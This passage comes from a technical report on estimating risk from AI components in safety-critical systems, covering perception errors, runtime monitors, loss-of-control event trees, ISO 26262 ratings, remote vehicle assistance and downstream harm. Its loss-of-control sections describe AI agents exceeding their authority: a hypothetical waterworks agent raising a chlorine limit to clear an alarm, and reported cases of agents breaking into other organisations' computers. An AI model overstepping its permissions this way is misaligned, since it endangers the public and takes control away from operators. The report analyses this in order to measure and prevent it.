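The limit is 200 missed signs per million. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 meets it if the system requires five or six detections in a set of 12 images, but not if it requires seven. Requiring five misses the fewest signs but causes the most false alerts. An aircraft passes only a couple of signs per flight, whereas ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 sets of images with no sign in view, and each could trigger a false alert. The crew would get a false alert about once in 11 taxi operations with five detections, once in 180 with six and once in 4,000 with seven. If the system also braked by itself, one false alert in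 11 operations would be unacceptable.

Patel and Jung examined the same conflict by measuring how many correct detections are lost when their detectors discard uncertain ones to reduce false detections. They chose a cut-off for uncertainty under one condition and applied it under another. Wherever the cut-off still held wrong detections below 1%, it kept at most 29% of the correct ones. Each discarded correct detection is a real car missing from the input to the vehicle's planning software. Patel and Jung conclude that a limit on wrong detections needs to be combined with a limit on missed objects.

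### Errors that persist through an encounter

The binomial formula assumes independent images, but a network without memory tends to give the same answer to similar images. Pai uses the assumption only to set requirements, which testers must then check with realistic data. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the target because they are derived mathematically from it, and that random behaviour lies between always being right and always being wrong. The paper concludes that any systematic behaviour that satisfies the requirements will also meet the target.

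A constructed example shows that this conclusion does not hold for the requirement on single images. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network misses it in every image, and the network misses each of the other signs at a rate of 0.099 per image. The average miss rate is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.099, or 0.0999, which satisfies the requirement of 0.1. The system misses every faded sign, or 1 sign in 1,000, and by the binomial formula it misses another 0.05 in 1,000 among the rest. The total is 1.05 missed signs in 1,000, about five times the target.

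Pai's call for realistic test data partly addresses this problem. The target is one of the requirements, so a team would discover the problem if it tested enough complete encounters, but not if it measured only the share of images with a correct detection, because that share meets the requirement. Such a team might not even film a faded sign, since a random sample of 2,200 signs has an 11% chance of containing none. To meet the target with the other signs at 0.099, no more than about one sign in 6,500 could be permanently invisible to the network.

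Persistent misses are common in machine vision. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes them to lasting features of the object and its surroundings, which largely determine whether a detector finds it. The paper models this by giving each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that tends to carry over from one moment to the next. In driving simulations, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared how collisions were affected by the detection rate for the car in front and by the longest gap between detections. Gap length had a much greater effect. A vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if every gap was short.

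*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a numerical example. A vehicle approaches a stopped car, and its tracking software drops the car after nine consecutive missed detections. Five more misses lead to a crash. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, the probability of a particular run of 14 is a negligible 10⁻¹⁴. But if one stopped car in 10,000 remains undetectable throughout the approach, the probability is at least 10⁻⁴, ten billion times higher.

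The remedy is to estimate the probability of the sequence of errors that causes the hazard. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this by defining hazardous patterns of errors across frames and linking the probability of each pattern to the probabilities of its single-frame errors. For example, if a vehicle repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car, it may also misjudge the car's speed and turn left in front of it. The link can differ between conditions, because rain may disturb many frames in a row while another cause would disturb only one. In the aircraft example, testers would record the number of misses for each sign and count the signs with seven or more misses.

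### Weighting the conditions

Some persistent errors have a cause the analyst can identify in advance, such as fog. The failure probability introduced earlier weights each input by how often it occurs, and the analyst can weight operating conditions the same way. This means estimating the probability of a missed sign under each condition, multiplying it by the condition's share of operations, and adding the products. In another constructed example, 98% of taxi operations are in clear air and 2% in fog.

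| Condition | Share of operations | Probability of a missed sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.98 | 0.00005 | 0.000049 |
| Fog | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.000200 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.000249 |

The total failure probability is above the target of 0.0002, and fog accounts for four-fifths of it. Halving the failure probability in clear air would reduce the total only to 0.000225, which is still too high, while halving it in fog would reduce the total to 0.000149. Without either change, the system would meet the target only at airports where fog affects less than about 1.5% of operations.

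The analyst has to apply the binomial formula within each condition before averaging. The two probabilities in the table correspond to miss rates of 0.1 per image in clear air and about 0.235 in fog. The average miss rate is then 0.103, which is below the tolerable 0.124. Putting this average into the formula gives a probability of 0.00006, only a quarter of the correct total, because the probability of an erroneous decision rises so steeply with the miss rate that the few foggy operations contribute disproportionately to the total. Fog also hides the sign from the pilots, so the alert is least reliable when they need it most.

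Random sampling produces little evidence about rare conditions such as fog. Of 26,393 randomly chosen images, only about 530 would show fog. Testers can record a larger share of foggy operations than occurs in service, as long as they weight the results by fog's actual share.

Evidence from one condition can also mislead in another. In Patel and Jung's experiment, four separately trained networks examined each scene, and the system discarded a detection if the networks were too unsure of it. A cut-off chosen to keep wrong detections below 10% of those accepted gave an average of 9% per frame in clear weather but 17% in rain. A standard measure of how well the uncertainty score separates wrong detections from correct ones did not fall in rain, so it did not reveal the problem. The main change was that wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections. The rain figures come from only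 24 recordings, which also differed from the others in location and traffic, and the comparison is inconclusive when counted by recording. The results still show that systems tested in clear weather need a separate test in rain.

### CUBICS

The fog example treats the two failure probabilities as known, but a probability based on 20 observations is less reliable than one based on 20,000. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method that keeps track of this difference. It divides the operational design domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain, low wind and night. For each situation, it records how often the component succeeded and failed, along with a measure of how limited the evidence is. It then combines the results, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

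The calculation uses subjective logic, which describes a claim by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. With no data, uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. As data accumulates, uncertainty approaches zero and the estimate approaches the observed success rate.

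The system may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns a probability of 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather when a failure occurs, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Herd and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data. They defined eight situations from rain, wind and time of day, gave each a known failure rate, and simulated 5,000 cycles of operation. The estimates started with complete uncertainty and approached the true rates, with wider error margins for rare situations than for common ones. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. Failure was unlikely in this test because the simulation met those assumptions by giving each situation a constant failure rate and always identifying the situation correctly.

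In the second experiment, Herd and colleagues trained an object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 real driving images labelled with weather and time of day. They counted how many of the people in the validation images the detector found.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
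| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled rate is close to the rate on a clear day and hides the poor result in fog. That result is based on only 22 people, and the evidence is even weaker if some of them appeared in the same image. Herd and colleagues recommend either restricting use in fog or collecting more data there. When data is plentiful but the detection rate is poor, they recommend improving the model.

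Combining the situations again gave an overall detection rate of 0.653, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio was between 15 and 25. As a standard deviation, the margin on the 65.3% grows only from about 0.3 percentage points to 1.4. The average stayed the same because the weights came from the same images as the counts, but it would change for a fleet with a different mix of weather. If 90% of the people a vehicle met appeared on clear days and 10% in fog at dawn or dusk, the expected rate would be 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 61%.

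Herd and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on the starting assumption. Changing it from very pessimistic to very optimistic moved the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283 and hardly changed the estimate for clear days. The most extreme case was a single truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. For this case, a plain count gives a detection rate of zero, while CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67.

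Wrong weather labels are a greater danger. When Herd and colleagues assigned some of the clear-day results to fog, the fog estimate became too optimistic. They conclude that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. However, their own formula suggests that they can create false precision in rare situations. If 1% of the clear-day results were wrongly labeled "fog, dawn or dusk", about 42 observations would join the original 22. The estimated detection rate would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

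The starting assumption also matters when failure probabilities are very small. Suppose the aircraft system passed 100 signs in fog and missed none. CUBICS would estimate its failure probability in fog as 1/102, or 0.0098, almost the figure in the constructed case above. The total would exceed the target even though the system had never failed in fog. After 131 flawless encounters, the estimate would be low enough for the total to meet the target. But this estimate is an expected value. By Patel and Jung's formula, the team would need about 400 flawless encounters to be 95% confident that the total meets the target.

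The method also shares some problems with simpler ones. It treats the outcomes within a situation as independent trials with a constant failure rate, so it does not solve the problem of the faded sign. Herd and colleagues note that failures may cluster in conditions that the labels do not distinguish, such as dark clothing at night, and that missing a person nearby matters more than missing one far away. Old results count as much as new ones, even if the model's accuracy has drifted. Finer situations help with clustering but leave less data for each one, since ten properties with three values each make 59,049 combinations. The total also leaves out any conditions that nobody listed.

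### Estimating uncertainty during operation

A long-run error rate helps to decide whether to use a system, but a vehicle could also use an estimate of the current probability of error, for instance to slow down when errors are likely. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) develops such an estimate for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself from a drop-off point to a free space. An object detector triggers the emergency brake when it finds an obstacle at a critical distance, and the aim is to calculate how reliable the detector is under the current conditions.

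The method starts with a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an object. Analysts trace the events that lead to the collision and follow from it. For each event, they list the relevant conditions, such as fog, lighting, road surface and speed, and set measurable limits for them. The worst of five fog grades, for example, means visibility below 60 metres. They then arrange the events in a fault tree and convert it into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes. An AND gate becomes a table that multiplies the probabilities of its inputs. Experts supply the first values, and simulation data can refine them.

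Other parts of the network describe the training data, the model and the tests. One input is the share of the training data that shows relevant scenarios. Another comes from Monte Carlo dropout, a technique that runs the model several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. While the car is driving, its sensors supply the current weather, road type and speed, which the network uses to calculate a new confidence value.

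Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather as the car drove. This showed that the software can produce a confidence value in real time. They report no comparison between these values and the detector's errors, so there is no evidence that the values are correct. Such a comparison would be simple in principle. If the network output 95% confidence 1,000 times, the detector should be wrong about 50 times. If it were wrong 120 times, the confidence would be too high, and a car that relied on it would drive too fast.

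Some of the inputs are also doubtful. A data set in which 2% of the images show fog gets the same coverage score whether that means 20 images or 20,000. The researchers refined the limits of safe operation with decision trees, which learn simple rules from simulation runs. In one lighting condition, the published rules exclude speeds above about 44 kilometres an hour but allow speeds above 57 if the rain is not too heavy. Driving faster could hardly make the car safer, so an engineer would have to check rules like these before a vehicle used them.

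In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested a different kind of monitor against real errors. They trained a small network to recognise when a LiDAR detector is missing something, based on activity inside the detector over four successive frames. In 918 of the 6,019 nuScenes frames used for the test, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

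The monitor was only modestly better than chance. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it rated the first as riskier about 70% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that took only a single frame as input. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also had to flag 76% of the frames without one. That makes about 870 correct warnings and 3,870 false ones, so only 18% of the warnings would be correct, compared with 15% if frames were flagged at random. At a setting that caught half of the misses, 27% of the warnings would be correct.

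The detector's own confidence was worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because such frames tend to contain more objects, and therefore more that the detector recognises with high confidence. A missed object may also produce no output, and so no low score that could reveal the error. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as an additional signal, not a standalone safeguard. An analyst who credits such a monitor in the risk calculation should therefore count both the misses it fails to catch and the stops or slowdowns its false warnings would cause.

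## Estimating loss of control

An erroneous decision is dangerous only if nothing corrects it in time. After estimating how often the AI component goes wrong, the analyst has to estimate how often neither the automation nor the people responsible can bring the system back to a safe state. Control engineers, accident researchers and AI developers all call such a failure "loss of control", but they mean different events, each of which needs its own measurements.

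### Three meanings of loss of control

To a control engineer, loss of control means that the physical process has left its safe region. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) defines such a region for a simulated delivery vehicle that learns to drive by trial and error. The vehicle must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight zones that endanger its cargo. A hazard review found that about 20 time steps in the zones would put the cargo at substantial risk, so one requirement limits the vehicle to 20. Its energy lasts 250 steps, so the limit is 8% of the longest possible mission.

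A limit like this is easy to measure, but the result can depend on how its wording is interpreted. The review counted the steps cumulatively, while the requirement is only that the vehicle must not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 steps. A vehicle that spent 15 steps in each of three unsafe zones would fail if the steps were added together, but could pass if each zone were counted separately.

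A process can also leave its safe region and return without help. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a problem called bursting in early adaptive controllers, which kept re-estimating their model of the plant as they ran. During steady operation, the signals varied too little to determine the model's coefficients, which slowly drifted until the plant began to oscillate. The oscillation varied the signals enough for the controller to correct its coefficients, and the plant settled down. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a controller is stable, and the analyst should record how often excursions occur, how long they last and how far they go.

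Accident researchers are more concerned with whether people can still intervene effectively. Williams and Yampolskiy draw on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, and that operators cannot understand the events leading to them. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. An operator at the waterworks could similarly have a working screen and valve but lose several minutes deciding whether to trust the model or the analyser.

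In discussions of AI agents, programs that plan and act on their own, loss of control often means that the AI has exceeded its authority. Suppose the waterworks authorizes an agent only to read pump records and draft maintenance orders, but the agent's login also lets it change the dosing controller. To clear a recurring alarm, the agent raises the chlorine limit from 4 to 6 milligrams per litre. The water may remain safe that day, and an operator could reverse the change in a minute, so a record of excursions or response times would not show the event.

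| Meaning | Example at the waterworks | Suitable measurements |
|---|---|---|
| The process leaves its safe region | The tank fills with water that contains no chlorine | Excursions per hour, with their length and size |
| People can no longer intervene effectively | The operator closes the outlet valve too late | Response times; share of responses that are correct and in time |
| The AI component exceeds its authority | The maintenance agent raises the chlorine limit | Unauthorised commands per 1,000 tasks, including blocked attempts |

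To count unauthorised commands, plant operators have to know which commands came from the AI. CISA and its partners recommend logging AI systems under an identity separate from those of other machines and human users.

### The time budget

An intervention works only if detection, decision and action together take less time than the hazard takes to develop. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 calls the available time the fault-tolerant time interval. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., 2026) proposes recording how long a vehicle takes to detect a fault, start its fallback and reach a safe state each time it needs the fallback.

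In a constructed example, water at the waterworks takes six minutes to flow from the analyser to the outlet valve. The analyser needs two minutes to produce a reading and the valve needs one minute to close, which leaves the operator three minutes to respond. In 60 drills, the operators take two minutes on average, but ten of the drills take longer than three minutes, so the operators are too late one time in six. If the works adds a login screen that takes another minute, the operators have only two minutes left, and if 24 of the 60 responses took longer than that, the failure rate rises to 40%. The analyst therefore needs the whole distribution of response times, because neither failure rate can be calculated from the average alone.

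On a road, the time an operator has to intervene can be much shorter. In the Tempe crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for even an attentive operator to respond.

Turning off the automation may not make the system safe. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has been detected and switched off. This is reasonable for a steering aid, because the driver is still steering. A driverless truck, however, has to keep steering until it stops. If it is travelling at 25 metres a second and slows by 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 125 metres and ten seconds to stop, and those ten seconds count towards the time budget.

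### An event tree

An event tree starts with one event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. In a hypothetical example, an AI component takes a process out of its safe region once per 1,000 hours. A monitor misses 5% of these events, and the operator fails to restore control in 20% of the events the monitor flags.

| Path | Calculation | Events per hour |
|---|---|---|
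| Monitor misses the event | 0.001 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Monitor flags it, operator fails | 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.20 | 0.00019 |
| Monitor flags it, operator succeeds | 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.80 | 0.00076 |

The first two paths end in loss of control, at a combined rate of 0.00024 events per hour, or about two in a year of continuous operation. The calculation assumes that operators never notice an event the monitor has missed, so it slightly overestimates the rate if they sometimes do.

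The tree also shows that improving the operator's reliability would help more than improving the monitor's, because operator failures cause about four-fifths of the uncontrolled events. Halving the operator's failure rate would reduce the total rate of uncontrolled events to 0.000145 per hour, while halving the monitor's miss rate would reduce it only to 0.00022.

These priorities change if the monitor uses the same sensors as the AI component. A dirty turbidity meter that causes errors in the chlorine model would then cause errors in the monitor too. If the monitor therefore misses 50% of the events, the rate becomes 0.001 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20), or 0.0006 per hour, which is more than five a year. The monitor's misses now cause five-sixths of the total, and halving the operator's failure rate would reduce the rate only to 0.00055 per hour. To measure the miss rate correctly, engineers have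 to test the monitor on events in which the AI component actually went wrong. A test with artificial faults and clean sensors might give a miss rate of 5% when the true rate is 50%.

The operator's 20% failure rate also depends on the monitor. If the monitor raises a false alarm every ten hours, the operator will see about 100 false alarms for every real alarm. CISA and its partners advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. A drill in which everyone expects an emergency is weak evidence of how an operator will respond after a month of false alarms. If the failure rate under those conditions were 40%, the original tree would give 0.00043 uncontrolled events per hour.

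### Overreliance and loss of manual skill

The operator's failure rate can also change over the years. CISA and its partners warn about overreliance and lost manual skills but give no measurements, so a plant has to collect its own. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a related process, "practical drift", in which daily work gradually departs from written procedures as people find more efficient ways to do it. These shortcuts may cause no trouble until an emergency requires the original procedure, so drills from when the AI was installed may no longer represent the operators' performance.

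Analysts can use a simulator to measure overreliance. Suppose the waterworks gives its operators 50 simulated storms in which the model recommends too low a dose, and they accept the recommendation in 15. In 50 similar storms without a recommendation, they choose too low a dose in 5. The error rates are 30% and 10%, so the bad advice raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. Without the second set of storms, the analyst would blame the AI for mistakes that the operators would have made anyway. The test should also include storms in which the model is right, because operators who reject every recommendation would otherwise get a perfect score.

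Manual skill needs a different test, in which the works switches the model off and times operators as they calculate and set the dose themselves. Timing should stop when the dose is correct, not when the operator first touches the controls. If the same operators are slower at each six-monthly test while colleagues who regularly dose by hand are not, loss of practice is the likely cause. CISA and its partners suggest that involving people in decisions helps to keep them trained, but an operator who only approves the model's recommendations gets little practice at calculating a dose.

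### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 includes the chance of human intervention in its risk rating. Schildbach explains that analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) and describes whether an average driver in a suitable condition could avoid the harm.

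The analyst adds the three ratings to find the automotive safety integrity level, which sets how strict the safety requirements are. A sum of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower sums, or a zero on any scale, require only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a lane-keeping system can wrongly steer a car towards the next lane on a busy motorway. The result could be fatal (S3), and the car is often on such roads (E4).

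| How hard the system steers | Controllability | Sum | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gently; the driver can easily correct it | C1 | 8 | B |
| Firmly; most drivers can correct it | C2 | 9 | C |
| Too hard for the driver to correct | C3 | 10 | D |

Moving from level B to D makes the development process stricter and, by Schildbach's figures, lowers the permitted rate of dangerous random hardware failures from 100 to 10 per billion hours. These limits don't apply to wrong outputs from a trained model, so the analyst can't compare them directly with the 0.00024 uncontrolled events per hour in the event tree.

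The table also shows how much the rating depends on the assumption about the driver. Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct MCAS similarly affected that system's rating. A manufacturer that claims C1 should therefore test ordinary drivers, including ones who have been relying on the system for an hour.

### When there is no driver

Schildbach concludes that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 for vehicles at automation level 3 or above, because the person inside may be untrained or unable to drive. This is clearly right for a robotaxi with a blind passenger, but more cautious for level 3, where a person is still supposed to take over when the system requests it. Under this rule, even the gentle steering error in the table would require level D.

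People outside the vehicle can sometimes prevent harm, for example by jumping out of the way, but *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on the safety analysis of AI-based driving, notes that they often have limited control over the event. Rating everything C3 is therefore safe, but the rating then no longer distinguishes a vehicle with an excellent backup system from one with none.

Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, try to restore that distinction. Their "transferability" rating describes how well the vehicle can switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, from T0 (a seamless, fully redundant transfer) to T3 (no usable fallback). A second rating, "predictability", describes how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do, on a scale from P0 to P3. A vehicle that brakes hard for no visible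 reason is less predictable. The combined controllability class is the transferability number plus a penalty of 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, capped at 3.

Suppose a truck's fallback is to pull onto the hard shoulder, which Shinde and colleagues would rate T1. At roadworks where barriers block the shoulder, the truck can only stop in its lane, which is T2. If drivers behind are also unlikely to anticipate the stop (P2), the combined class is 2 + 1 = 3. For an event with the highest severity and exposure, the truck would correspond to level B on an ordinary motorway, assuming other drivers can predict its behaviour there, and to level D at the roadworks. Shinde and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of gap between the designed and achievable fallback. The company would then have to collect more evidence, qualify its claim or keep the truck away from such roads.

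They also base the rating on the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate. If the truck stopped safely in 50 out of 50 independent tests, the company could be 95% confident only that the true success rate was above about 94%. To prevent double counting, they normally bar a company from using the same fallback both to justify a better controllability rating and to satisfy the resulting integrity level.

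The proposal gives the analyst something to measure when there is no driver, but it has not been validated. Shinde and colleagues offer no trial data, describe the addition rule as illustrative, and intend the combined class to supplement the standard's own rating rather than replace it. Predictability also has limited value for people who have no room to move, such as a cyclist beside a wall who may know exactly where a truck is heading and still be unable to avoid it.

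### Remote assistance

Companies with driverless vehicles employ remote staff to assist them, but these staff may be unable to take over the driving. In early 2026, seven companies answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey about this work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that the truck developer's remote staff can advise a truck but cannot steer or brake it. If nobody replies to a truck's request, the truck is meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox gave a similar assurance about its robotaxis.

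Waymo told the senator in its letter that a reply takes seconds and that the vehicle remains responsible for avoiding collisions. Tesla allows more intervention. As a last resort, its staff can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, focuses partly on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Average one-way latencies ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and there is no federal standard for latency. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study has established a dangerous level for remote advice.

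When remote operators only advise the vehicle, as Waymo's do, their thinking time matters more than network latency. Waymo's median latency is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from its centres in the Philippines. At 35 miles an hour, a vehicle travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 78 metres in the five seconds that an operator might need to answer. Latency matters more for Tesla's remote driving, because every steering correction has to travel over the network. Tesla did not disclose its latency, but with a delay of 300 milliseconds, a car going 10 miles an hour would move 1.3 metres before it responded.

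The number of operators also affects the time budget. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles ask for help, and all seven companies refused to disclose that figure. Waymo says only that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

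Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles made one request an hour and each request took an agent 30 seconds. On average, 25 of the 70 agents would be busy. But if a power cut disabled the traffic lights across a city and 1,000 vehicles asked for help at once, the agents could answer only 140 a minute, and the last vehicle would wait about seven minutes. Waiting may be harmless in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing. An analyst therefore needs to know the peak demand as well as the average.

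Human help can also make a safe situation dangerous. On 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

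The companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. The doubt is justified in particular when a vehicle asks an agent for information it is uncertain about, such as whether a bus has active signals, because it then has less basis for rejecting a wrong answer. If an agent instead suggests a path while a cyclist is approaching, the vehicle can detect the cyclist and wait.

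The event tree above has no branch for this kind of failure, because its operator can only restore control or fail. The analyst should add wrong advice as another starting event. As a hypothetical example, if a fleet makes 100 safety-related requests an hour, agents give a dangerous answer to one in 1,000, and the vehicles reject half of those answers, the fleet will act on dangerous advice 0.05 times an hour on average, or once every 20 hours. Most of these cases may end without harm, as the one in Austin did, but the calculation should still include them.

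### AI agents and industrial control

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. The best-known cases involved computer networks, not physical equipment. Counting these incidents does not give a failure rate for an industrial plant, which would also require the number of comparable tasks. The cases are still relevant because many pumps and valves take commands from networked computers.

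A plant could test an agent on the plant's own tasks, but it would need about 3,000 independent tasks without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the agent exceeds its authority in fewer than one task in 1,000. This figure comes from the formula that Patel and Jung use for perception errors. The tasks would also need to include situations in which exceeding its authority would help the agent complete the task, such as a recurring alarm that it could clear by changing a limit.

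Restricting access is more reliable than predicting the agent's behaviour. CISA and its partners prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. The maintenance agent at the waterworks could then read a copy of the pump records but would have no connection through which to change the chlorine limit. The analyst would still have to estimate how often this separation might fail, for example because a technician opens a temporary connection and forgets to close it.

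The agencies strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control because the models may produce plausible but false information. Requiring a person to approve each decision does not fully solve this problem, because the false information may mislead that person.

The agencies recommend limiting the active control that AI has without human involvement. They also want plants to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for doing so in advance. Human approval is practical only if there is enough time for it. An operator has time to check a change in the chlorine dose that will take 40 minutes to reach the analyser, but not a command that could burst a pipe in two seconds. A conventional pressure limit or relief valve has to protect the pipe without waiting for the model or the operator.

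## Estimating downstream harm

A driverless taxi that stops by mistake on an empty street costs its owner a fare, but if it stops in front of an ambulance, a patient may die. The analyst's sixth task is to estimate such downstream harm, including who else suffers, how much and for how long. This harm depends mostly on what surrounds the AI component and how many copies of it are running.

### Four routes

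Harm can spread by four routes. It can spread physically, as a toxic release or a blocked road does, or through a service that others need, such as power, water or transport. It can spread through a shared model, which can produce the same error in many places at once. It can also spread through people, who lose trust or change their behaviour. The table applies these routes to the waterworks in the earlier examples.

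| Route | Example | Quantity to measure | Where to stop counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Unchlorinated water flows into the mains | People reached, and how much each drinks | When the water at the taps is safe again |
| Service | The operator shuts the outlet valve and the town runs dry | Person-hours without water | At users whose own reserves cover the gap |
| Shared model | A neighbouring works runs the same model in the same storm | Copies that fail in one event, and the yearly chance of such an event | At the last copy that meets the same trigger |
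| Human | Residents stop drinking tap water | People who change their behaviour, and for how long | When behaviour returns to normal, or a later decision explains it better |

For a blocked road, the analyst measures harm in physical terms, as the length of the blockage and the number of vehicles it holds up, and stops counting when traffic flows normally again.

If the operator closes the valve for six hours and 20,000 people depend on the waterworks, the loss is 120,000 person-hours without water. If a water tower holds four hours' supply, the loss falls to 40,000 person-hours. A hospital with no reserve needs a separate entry, because an hour without water has different consequences there. The bottling plant's lost production also counts, but a supermarket that fills the empty shelf with another brand loses almost nothing, so the analyst can stop tracing the harm at the plant.

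The human route is the hardest to measure. If 2,000 residents each buy two litres of bottled water a day for 90 days, they buy 360,000 litres. The works could check this estimate by comparing local sales with those in the same months of the previous year. Counting newspaper articles is easier, but it measures attention rather than trust.

A model shared by two towns adds no new type of loss. The analyst records illness in the second town as illness, and uses the fact that the towns share a model only to estimate how likely both are to be harmed together.

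In every case, the analyst should also subtract the harm that would have occurred anyway. For example, a power cut delays ambulances even in a city without driverless cars.

### Exposure and vulnerability as multipliers

Of the three components of risk that Zanotti and colleagues distinguish, exposure (who the hazard could reach) and vulnerability (how easily it harms them) matter most for downstream harm. Even a minimal hazard, they point out, can carry a high risk when exposure is high. They give no formula, but multiplication is a natural choice, since the risk is zero if any component is:

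expected harm = hazardous states × people exposed to each × share of those people harmed

In a hypothetical example, a fleet of driverless cars blocks a street 100 times in an ordinary year. Once in ten years, a power cut causes 60 more blockages in a single day. These blockages last longer because recovery crews are busy. More ambulances are also on the road, and a delay is more dangerous because the detours are blocked too.

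| | Ordinary year | Day of the power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages | 100 | 60 |
| Length of each | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Ambulances a day on the street | 3 | 4.5 |
| Ambulances delayed per blockage (exposure) | 0.042 | 0.19 |
| Patients harmed per delayed ambulance (vulnerability) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected patients harmed | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Averaged over ten years, the power cut adds 0.11 patients a year, more than all the ordinary blockages together, and brings the total to about 0.20. An analyst who averaged exposure and vulnerability over all the blockages and then multiplied would get 0.13, a third too low, because the three factors rise on the same day. The analyst needs to estimate the factors separately for each situation and multiply them before averaging.

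Treating exposure and vulnerability as separate multipliers also shows who can reduce the harm. The company can reduce exposure by keeping its cars off the streets around a hospital, and the city can reduce vulnerability by stationing a second ambulance on the other side of the district.

### Common causes and the beta factor

The number of copies matters even if the average number of failures stays the same. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each with a yearly chance of 0.001 of stopping in traffic, the expected number of stops is 1,000 × 0.001, or one a year. If the failures are independent, the binomial chance of ten or more stops in a year is about 1 in 9 million.

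Now suppose that every stop has the same cause, which has a 0.001 probability of occurring each year and stops all 1,000 vehicles together. The expected number of stops per year is still one (0.001 × 1,000). But the chance of ten or more stops in a year is now 1 in 1,000, about 9,000 times higher than if the vehicles stopped independently.

In real fleets, some failures are independent and others come from a cause common to all the units. Reliability engineers describe this mixture with the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from the common cause. If a unit's yearly probability of failure is 0.001 and the beta factor is 0.1, the common cause has a yearly probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, and the remaining failures are independent.

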